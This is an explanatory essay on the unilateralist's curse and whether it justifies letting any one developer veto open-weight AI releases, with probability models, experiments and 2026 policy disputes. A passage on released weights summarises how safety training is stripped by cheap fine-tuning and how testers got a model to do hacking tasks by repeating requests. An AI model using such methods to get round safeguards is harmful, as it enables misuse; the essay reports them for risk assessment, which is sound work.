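# The unilateralist's curse as a case for asymmetric vetoes over AI model release

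## What is the unilateralist's curse, and what veto is it used to defend?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a step too often when each of several well-meaning actors can take it alone, based on their own estimate of its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because several companies at the same time can each publish a capable model they have trained, in a form that nobody can later take back. One possible remedy is a rule that a model can be released only if every developer agrees, so that any one of them can veto it.

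Suppose five developers have equally capable AI models, and each considers whether publishing its model would do more good than harm. Outside researchers could study the model and small firms could build on it, but someone planning a cyberattack could use it too. Four developers conclude that publication is too dangerous. The fifth is just as conscientious and has much the same evidence, but it concludes that the benefits are larger and publishes. The four refusals then make very little difference, because anyone who wants a model that capable can download the fifth developer's.

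The fifth developer need not be reckless or greedy. Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor cares only about the common good and that the step has the same value whoever takes it. Some actors overestimate that value and others underestimate it. A harmful step is taken if even one actor overestimates its value enough to think it worthwhile, and each additional actor makes this more likely. The most optimistic actor therefore decides for the whole group, and the effect is large even with a handful of actors.

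Their clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. The country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In a hypothetical example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The average global temperature falls by almost one degree, which affects the other nineteen too.

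A third case is closer to publishing a model because it involved releasing information. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. The curse is a claim about how often a group will go wrong, so any particular lone actor may still have been right.

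### Releases, training runs and approval rules

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Open weights are those a developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter them. The usual alternative is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and customers send it requests. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares the two in a model of social welfare. A host can monitor use and withdraw the service, but hosting may concentrate access in one company, expose users' prompts to it and shut out people who cannot pay or do not qualify. There are also intermediate arrangements. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems a company keeps for internal use to unrestricted publication of weights,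 data and code.

The other step a veto might cover is scaling, which means training a model with substantially more computing power than earlier ones. Developers decide to scale before there is a finished model to test. Alaga and Schuett warn in *Coordinated Pausing* that as developers scale models up, new capabilities can emerge unintentionally and unpredictably, and some might be dangerous.

An approval rule fixes how many yes votes a step needs. For open weights the number is at present one. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from a European think tank, the decision rests solely on the judgment of each model's developer, and no shared standards guide it. A group of developers that wanted to decide together could set the number higher. For five members the possibilities look like this:

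| Approval rule | Yes votes needed | Refusals that stop the step |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 5 |
| Majority | 3 | 3 |
| Supermajority (here four-fifths) | 4 | 2 |
| All | 5 | 1 |

The bottom row is the asymmetric veto, under which a step needs every member's consent. The members have equal power, but the rule treats going ahead and holding back differently, since any member can prevent a release and none can force one on the others.

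In the opening case, every rule except the first would have kept the model private, because four of the five developers objected. So the case illustrates the curse but gives no special support to the asymmetric veto. The veto and a majority vote give different results only when one or two of the five object. Anyone who prefers the veto has to explain why those one or two should prevail.

### The argument in five premises

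The case for the asymmetric veto runs as follows.

1. Several actors can take the step.
2. One of them is enough: once one has taken it, the restraint of the others cannot prevent its effects.
3. Their estimates of its value contain errors, and those errors are at least partly independent of one another.
4. Nobody can undo the step.
5. A wrong release costs far more than a wrong block.

Therefore the step should need the consent of all.

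A wrong release goes ahead although its true value is negative, and a wrong block stops a release whose true value is positive. The stakes ratio, R, is the harm done by a wrong release divided by the harm done by a wrong block. If R is 20, one wrong release does as much damage as twenty wrong blocks. The argument here is about releases. It can also be applied to scaling by replacing "release" with "training run", but each premise would then need its own support.

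The easiest premise to document is that several actors can take the step. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models now available, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The gap was small on some dangerous skills a year earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it was about to publish. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI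 performed comparably.

Withholding a model does not keep the number of capable actors down for long, either. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for fear of misuse. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers at Brown University replicated the model before OpenAI released it, using open-source components and information that OpenAI had published.

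The original mathematics assumes that errors are independent. Developers who read the same test results will make some of the same mistakes, so the premise above requires only partial independence.

Almost nobody disputes that a release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Microsoft (2026) concedes in a letter defending open weights that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

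People disagree about the relative harm of the two errors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for a high R. If a model had expert-level knowledge of virology, publishing its weights could let people with no expertise engineer catastrophic biological weapons, so releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. Microsoft argues that a wrong block is also harmful, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders who lack comparable models cannot detect, simulate or respond to coming threats. Commey argues more precisely that withholding a model delays defenders more than adversaries if sophisticated adversaries can steal, copy or buy a substitute faster than ordinary defenders can obtain one. Commey does not conclude from this that release is right, since misuse by less capable attackers and irreversible losses can still justify withholding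 the model. How harmful a refusal is depends on the model and on who else has a similar one.

### Where the preference for blocking comes from

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to produce the curse. They are a good reason not to let one actor decide for everybody, but they don't favour stopping a release over making it. Suppose the same five developers make the same errors, but a release now needs five yes votes instead of one. The least optimistic developer then decides, and a beneficial release fails whenever any one developer underestimates it badly enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling. In a spoiler case, any one actor can prevent a step, so the group takes it too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as formally equivalent to the original problem with the sign reversed.

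"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses an asymmetric veto as its main real-world illustration. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block any non-procedural resolution. The Soviet Union used that power in the Council's early years to keep applicants out of the UN, and the United States, Russia and China have used it since. Some of those vetoes presumably served national interests, but others may have reflected an honest minority view of the common good, which is the situation the curse describes. Under the paper's proposed norm, the principle of conformity, actors should therefore become less ready to act alone or to block alone, by enough to remove the curse.

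The preference for blocking therefore has to come from premises 4 and 5, which give separate reasons for it. The step is irreversible, and a wrong release does more harm than a wrong refusal. Irreversibility matters because members who refuse this year can consent next year, when they know more, but they cannot undo a release once they have consented to it. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value. People who discuss the curse are familiar with the connection. The entry on the curse at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists Stefan Schubert and Ben Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) as further reading.

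The argument for letting one refusal prevail is most persuasive when a release is both permanent and potentially disastrous, and when waiting does little harm. Irreversibility alone would justify little, because nobody can recall the weights of a weak model either, and that hardly matters. A large possible harm alone is also a weaker reason than it looks, because a developer who finds that a hosted model is dangerous can switch it off, though some damage may already have happened. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to persist in a milder form even for reversible steps, because people spend resources undoing mistakes and harm occurs before anyone notices.

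### Who has made the argument about AI

No published work appears to make the full argument from the unilateralist's curse to a single-member veto over AI releases. The version above combines parts of the argument from different authors, some of whom would probably not accept the whole.

Soon after the original paper, Bostrom considered what happens when many developers have capabilities near the frontier, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If there are enough developers, he expects at least one to be willing to press on towards superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards. This resembles the curse because a single actor can cause the bad outcome, and more actors make it more likely. But the cause here is competitive pressure, which would exist even if every team judged the danger correctly, because a team that stops for six months to work on safety may lose its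 lead to a less careful rival. Bostrom suggests that some institutional arrangement for robust global coordination may be preferable, and that having fewer actors might make such an arrangement easier to reach.

People sometimes apply the term directly to AI. A forum post, *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, presents the GPT-4chan episode as a case study in the curse. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had trained a model on 3.3 million threads from 4chan, a notoriously toxic message board, and then let it post there. The episode is a reasonable example of someone acting on his own judgment, but it did far less damage than premise 5 requires.

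Other authors have proposed ways for one party to stop a step, for reasons other than the curse. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, and other developers pause too once notified. One bad result halts several companies, but the trigger is a failed test rather than a member's refusal. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue for binding vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI research, chiefly to prevent military use. They reason that responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody has both the authority and the duty to say no, and that institutions which do say no fall behind competitors. Their veto has predefined triggers, collective decision-making and a right of appeal, and it exempts publication. This is very different from letting any one developer stop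 another's release based on its own estimate.

Few of the people one might expect to want such a rule are campaigning for it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, notes that a few AI safety organisations have proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but all of them describe this as collateral damage. Most proposals about release concern evidence instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for thorough testing and independent risk evaluation before suspect models are released, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which the permitted degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety and context. These proposals do not specify how many people must review the evidence and agree. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to think this number matters too, which is that people often still disagree about whether to go ahead after a thorough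 briefing and a joint discussion. Five developers with the same test results may therefore still reach five different estimates.

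## Why does the most optimistic actor decide?

When any of the five developers in the opening example can release alone, only the highest of their estimates determines whether a release happens, because if that one is negative, so are the rest. Bostrom and colleagues express this as a simple probability model that lets us calculate how strong the curse is and what would weaken it.

### The model

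Let V* be the true value of the step. It is positive if the step would do more good than harm and negative otherwise, and nobody knows which. Each of N actors forms an estimate, V* + d, where d is that actor's error. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. An actor proceeds if its estimate is greater than zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that everyone ought to decline. An actor declines as long as its error is smaller than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). The step stays untaken only if all N actors decline. Since the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that everyone declines is F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one actor proceeds is therefore:

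P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Let V* be −1 and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The harm from the step then equals the size of a typical error. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor wrongly proceeds 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one actor proceeds is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four and 57.8% with five. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four actors, but by their own formula it does so only with five. This difference does not affect the argument.

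The probability that someone takes the step rises towards 1 as more actors join. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove this in an endnote to an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and identify one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the step's harm exceeds that maximum, nobody can overestimate its value by enough to take it, however many actors there are.

The same arrangement works very well when the step is good. If V* is +1, a lone actor mistakenly declines 15.9% of the time, but five actors miss the opportunity only if all five badly underestimate its value, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Letting anyone act alone therefore almost eliminates the mistake of missing a good step, but makes the mistake of taking a bad one much more common.

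The chance that someone acts also depends on how harmful the step is. With five actors, someone takes a step worth −0.5 about 84% of the time, a step worth −2 about 11% of the time, and a step worth −3 less than 1% of the time. Very harmful steps are rare because someone has to be very wrong to take them. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm, is greatest when the step's true value, V*, is near −1. The curse therefore makes a catastrophic step likely only if the typical errors in people's estimates of it are similarly large, or if very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies.

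The model assumes that actors are neither selfish nor biased, so their errors average out to zero. Self-interest would add further ways to go wrong, since what benefits one actor may harm everyone else. General optimism would also raise the risk, but Bostrom and colleagues treat it as a separate problem because an optimistic actor would make the same mistake even if there were no other actors. General pessimism could partly offset the curse, although they suspect it is rare. Removing reckless and overconfident members would therefore make a group safer, but it would not remove the curse.

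### Auctions and juries

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an object that is worth the same to all of them, and each has to estimate that value. The highest bid will usually come from the company with the highest estimate. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to pay too much. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has overestimated. Bostrom and colleagues model the unilateralist's curse on the winner's curse. But while an overoptimistic bidder loses its own money, an overoptimistic unilateralist harms others.

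Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 holds that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the average of the group's estimates, which moves closer to the true value as the group grows because individual errors cancel out. The highest estimate, however, moves further away, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusually large error. The table shows both effects for a step whose true value is −1.

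| Number of actors | Chance that the highest estimate is positive | Average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds V* | Chance that the average estimate is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.56 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.16 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 1.54 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 1.87 | under 0.001% |

Five developers who acted on their average estimate would make this mistake about once in eighty cases. If any one of them could act alone, the same five, with the same evidence and the same errors, would make it more than half the time. Together they have enough information to avoid most of these mistakes, but acting on only the highest estimate, or only the lowest, as in a spoiler case, discards most of that information.

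### How a rational actor would correct for the curse

So far the actors have acted on their own estimates without adjusting them. A more careful developer would notice that its decision often makes no difference, because another developer will release an equally capable model anyway. The decision matters only if all the others decline, so the developer should estimate the value of a release assuming that they all have. Their refusals are evidence that a release is worth less than the developer thought. Careful bidders in auctions make the same adjustment, known as bid shading, when they bid what the object would be worth given that their bid won.

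A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, works through a simple version of this. The step is equally likely to be good or bad, and each actor privately receives a signal that is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are five actors who all follow their signals, and one receives a good signal. If its decision matters, the other four must have received bad signals. One of those cancels its own good signal, and the remaining three make the odds 27 to 1 that the step is bad. The actor should decline, even though it has not spoken to the others.

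But the others can reason in the same way, and if they do, everyone will decline whatever their signal. A refusal then gives no information about an actor's signal, so an actor with a good signal again has reason to act on it. The post's solution is for each actor to proceed on a good signal only some of the time, with a probability of about 15% when there are fifteen actors.

This helps, but less than one might hope. The post's formulas imply that these fifteen actors would take a bad step about 43% of the time, compared with almost 99% if they simply followed their signals, and would miss a good step about 18% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* shows that as the group grows, the chance of taking a bad step levels off instead of rising towards certainty. It can level off high or low, depending on how accurate the signals are and how bad each error is compared with the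 other. Private caution is a poor substitute for pooling what they know, since a majority vote among the same fifteen would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a technical report accompanying the original paper, examines whether any actor would have a reason to abandon such a strategy. He assumes that the actors have the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. He proves that the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can improve the expected result by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. If the strategy involves chance, however, the equilibrium is weak. One actor could go back to acting on every good signal without worsening the expected result, so it has no particular reason to remain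 careful, but the curse would return in full if they all did this.

Armstrong adds that the actors might do even better if they could take on different roles. Bostrom and colleagues give a deliberately silly example in which only the tallest person able to take the step may decide. With five actors and a true value of −1, this rule alone would cut the risk from 57.8% to 15.9%, the same as with a single actor, but the group would then depend entirely on one person's judgment.

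When actors have numerical estimates and not just good or bad signals, they don't need to randomise. Each can set a threshold above zero and proceed only if its estimate exceeds it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the true values of possible steps and the errors in actors' estimates both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. A lone actor should proceed on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

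The figure for four actors is easier to understand by considering an actor whose estimate is exactly 1. Most steps have values near zero, and the errors in estimates vary as much as the values do, so an actor that knows only its own estimate should expect the true value to be half of it, or 0.5. If the actor also knows that the three others' estimates were below 1, the expected value falls to about zero, so it gains nothing on average by going ahead.

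With this threshold, four actors take a step worth −1 about 9% of the time, down from 49.9%. They also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happened before. Despite these misses, the threshold gives the highest expected value of any shared threshold in this model.

The thresholds rest on demanding assumptions. Every actor has to know how many others there are, how valuable such steps usually are and how large the errors tend to be. The errors must be independent, and everyone must know that the others are using the same threshold. A developer that doesn't know how many rivals have an equally capable model could not work out its threshold. It would also need to know how cautious those rivals are, because a refusal is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who would act on slight encouragement than from someone who hardly ever acts. Bostrom and colleagues doubt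 that people could often make this correction in practice, partly because the value of a real decision rarely comes as a single number.

### Do people make the correction?

Experiments on bidding suggest that many people don't consider what another person's decision implies. In an experiment Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, buyers made offers without knowing an object's exact value, and the seller's acceptance gave information about that value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares their results with several theories. When ignoring what the seller's acceptance implied would lead buyers to offer too much, they bid 3.78 on average, while fully rational players would have bid about 3. When ignoring it would lead them to offer too little, they bid 0.74 on average, and the rational bid was about 1. When ignoring it made no difference, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational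 amount of 2. A failure to consider what the other side's decision implies explains all three results well, while general recklessness or timidity cannot easily explain them.

Experience and money at stake may help bidders avoid overbidding. The LessWrong post cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that firms' bidding in United States federal auctions was impressively rational. But those firms lose their own money when they overbid, which gives them a reason to learn. Someone deciding for everybody else may not have that reason.

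Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on the unilateralist's curse in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone had the same goal but different information, and any one person could impose the outcome on the group. People often acted alone when their own information made that outcome look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. Overall, they acted alone too often, as the theory predicts.

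Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which the theory leaves out. This made some participants decline to act even when acting looked worthwhile. The tendency to act too often was usually stronger, but aversion to responsibility reduced it when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A handful of AI developers considering a dangerous release may be closer to that situation than to the average experiment. If so, the model's 57.8% could overstate how often they would go wrong, although choices in a hypothetical scenario are weak evidence of what a company would do with a product it hopes to launch.

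In one of the games, one of two boxes contained a reward. The group opened box A by default, but if even one member chose box B, the whole group had to open that instead. Each player received a private hint and the probability that it was correct. *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game by a student, Baldava, includes rough formulas fitted to the data. According to these, players in groups of three acted when they were about 76% confident, close to the best threshold of 75%. For a group of fifty, the best threshold rises to about 97%, but the players' threshold only to about 77%. These are Baldava's approximations, not results that Lewis and colleagues reported, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They do suggest that people's mistake is hardly becoming more cautious as the number of others who could act increases.

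### When actors make the same mistakes

All the probabilities so far assume that the actors' errors are independent. If five developers instead rely on the same flawed safety test and interpret it identically, their estimates are always equal, so either all five release or none does. For a step worth −1, the chance of a wrong release is then 15.9%, the same as with a single developer, so the curse disappears.

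Real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. If half of the variation in each developer's error comes from a source they all share, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that at least one of the five wrongly proceeds falls from 57.8% to about 41%. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it is about 26%, well above the figure for a single developer. The small independent part of each error is enough for the curse to persist, because only one estimate has to be above zero for the step to be taken.

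Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also leave the group's members with less to gain from consulting one another. With independent errors, the average of five estimates is wrongly positive for a step worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 that rises to nearly 10%, and at 0.9 to about 15%, hardly better than asking one developer. No method of counting votes will reveal a mistake that everybody has made. But in an endnote, Bostrom and colleagues cite work by Krishna Ladha showing that majority voting can tolerate some correlation without becoming less reliable.

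Shared errors also change how cautious a rational actor should be. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, attributes to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock the practice of becoming even more confident in a conclusion when forecasters whose views don't usually correlate agree on it. Four refusals from developers who ran their own tests are therefore much stronger evidence against a release than four refusals based on one widely circulated report. In the second case, a fifth developer that has also read the report and still disagrees has less reason to defer, since the other four may amount to little more than one opinion.

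## Do AI model releases and larger training runs fit the argument?

Publishing a model's weights fits the first four premises closely. Offering the same model only on the developer's servers fits them less well, because the developer can later switch it off. Larger training runs also fit less well, because the developer can stop them and they affect outsiders only indirectly. An argument that supports a veto over open weights may therefore not support one over hosted access or larger training runs.

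### Who can publish a near-frontier model

Every developer that has trained a near-frontier model can publish it, even if it chooses not to. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all launched models that month that customers can reach only through the developers' servers, though nothing technical stopped them from publishing the weights. At about the same time, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes how Mistral of France did the same with an improved version of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4. Counting DeepSeek and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, at least eight companies are able to publish a near-frontier model.

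The best published models are close to the best hosted ones on some tests and well behind on others. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. The gap is wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists scores of 74.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot measured its model's performance itself, and news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* cautioned at the launch that nobody had independently checked the figures.

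In the probability model described earlier, at least one of eight independent developers would take a step worth −1 about 75% of the time. But developers reach a given level of capability at different times. If three get there first, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 40%, and it rises towards 75% as the other five catch up, which currently takes months.

The number of people able to publish can also grow in less predictable ways. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version, so that it could watch for misuse before publishing the next. This did not stop researchers at Brown University from building their own copy. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied and were approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan. Anyone with a copy could publish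 it, so each approval added a person who could make the decision for everybody.

*Beyond the Binary* points out that a company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company considers too dangerous to release openly. But the harm a release does depends on what people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Once one of five equivalent models is public, publishing a second adds little risk, so the curse mostly concerns the first release at each level of capability.

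The same publication warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Ten releases, each only slightly more capable than the one before, could take the public from a harmless model to a dangerous one without any single release looking harmful to its developer. A veto over individual releases would miss this danger too, unless the members considered the cumulative risk.

### Why published weights stay public

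Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers commonly publish their models, can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair copies that people have downloaded, and those people may never install a corrected version, whereas a company that hosts its model can correct a fault for every user at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that after release a developer permanently loses the ability to reliably detect misuse, strengthen the safeguards, decide who has access or withdraw the model.

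Developers can still limit the damage a little. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. A replacement helps with ordinary users, who want the best model available, but someone who wants the dangerous version has no reason to upgrade.

The size of the largest models also limits who can run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, and IT之家 notes that a single computer with a consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running it. But people can rent larger machines from cloud companies, which could refuse customers they suspected. Cloud companies, rather than the developer, would therefore have some control over who uses a very large model after its release.

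Safeguards are also less effective after a model's weights are released. Some are filters and monitoring systems that run on the host's servers, outside the model. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three tests, but warns that the protections on its servers don't apply when people run the model themselves. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The released weights include the effects of that training, but anyone who has them can remove those effects with further training.

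Removing a model's safeguards takes little money, data or time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, in one of which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards, and in a third, even harmless training data weakened them. AISI says a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who got it to comply without any retraining by repeating the request.

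A more durable approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI and its collaborators found that this approach resisted later tampering more than ten times as well as defences added after training. In October 2026, however, AISI reported that filtering the data was effective in open-weight protein models but that the effect might not last if someone trained the models further. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In its own test of the ability to write attacks, the released model solved 81% of the problems, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. If those figures are right, the precaution removed only about a tenth of the ability it was meant to limit.

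The best available check before an irreversible release is to attack the model as an adversary would. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models by training copies for harmful tasks, and reported that the copies stayed below its threshold for high capability. A developer learns more from this than from testing the version trained to refuse harmful requests, but the result depends on how hard the developer tries.

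### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

Developers who accept all these facts still disagree about whether to publish. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Its performance approached that of the leading American models, and within days there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a proposal to ban Chinese models.

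On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter against restrictions, which Microsoft also published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the weekend, and more than 200 organisations eventually signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

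The signatories' case begins with the benefits of controlling a model. A university or start-up can build on it without paying to train one, and can use a small specialised model where a frontier model would be wasteful. It can also keep its data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition among the many companies that adapt and host open models lowers prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of work that commercial services would probably never have supported. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. AISI, which gives some of the plainest warnings about irreversible misuse, also says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

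The signatories also argue that openness makes AI safer. Closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if the economy relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. If many teams can examine a model, they can find more of its weaknesses and develop protections. The signatories want rules that respond to demonstrated harms instead of assuming that closed systems are safer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. It also says that legitimate users, such as authorised security testers, need open models for their work.

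The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Open-source software is a good precedent for finding faults but a less helpful one for misuse, because an attacker can keep using their own copy of a model after others have corrected theirs.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

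But he disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global and include China. He does not suggest that developers should vote on one another's releases.

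The two sides agree that nobody can recall published weights, but disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. The unilateralist's curse depends on this kind of honest uncertainty about the value of a release. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act as capabilities grew.

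Better evidence does not necessarily settle the question. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was published on 23 July, four days before K3's weights were due. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

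From the same results, an optimist could correctly conclude that K3 adds little to what attackers can already use, and a pessimist could correctly reply that anyone would soon be able to download a model that can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network by itself once it has initial access. Moonshot published the weights, and nobody yet knows whether that was a mistake.

When people still disagree after seeing the same tests, that is the best available evidence that their errors are partly independent. Developers' practices also differ. A 2024 CFG assessment cited in *Beyond the Binary* found that some had thorough safety procedures while others had no structured framework. But developers could still all make the same mistake, because researchers cannot yet reliably measure how well a safeguard would withstand a real attack.

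### Hosted access

Any of several companies can misjudge a dangerous model and decide to host it, but hosting gives the company a chance to correct the error. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*. A government could not do the same to a model already stored on thousands of private computers. The episode also explains some of the demand for open weights, since a European company that relies on a hosted American model can lose access to it if the US government restricts it.

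A host can also choose its customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic offers Mythos mainly to organisations that have passed a verification programme. A developer that is unsure about a model can therefore start with a few trusted users and learn from what happens before deciding whether to release it more widely.

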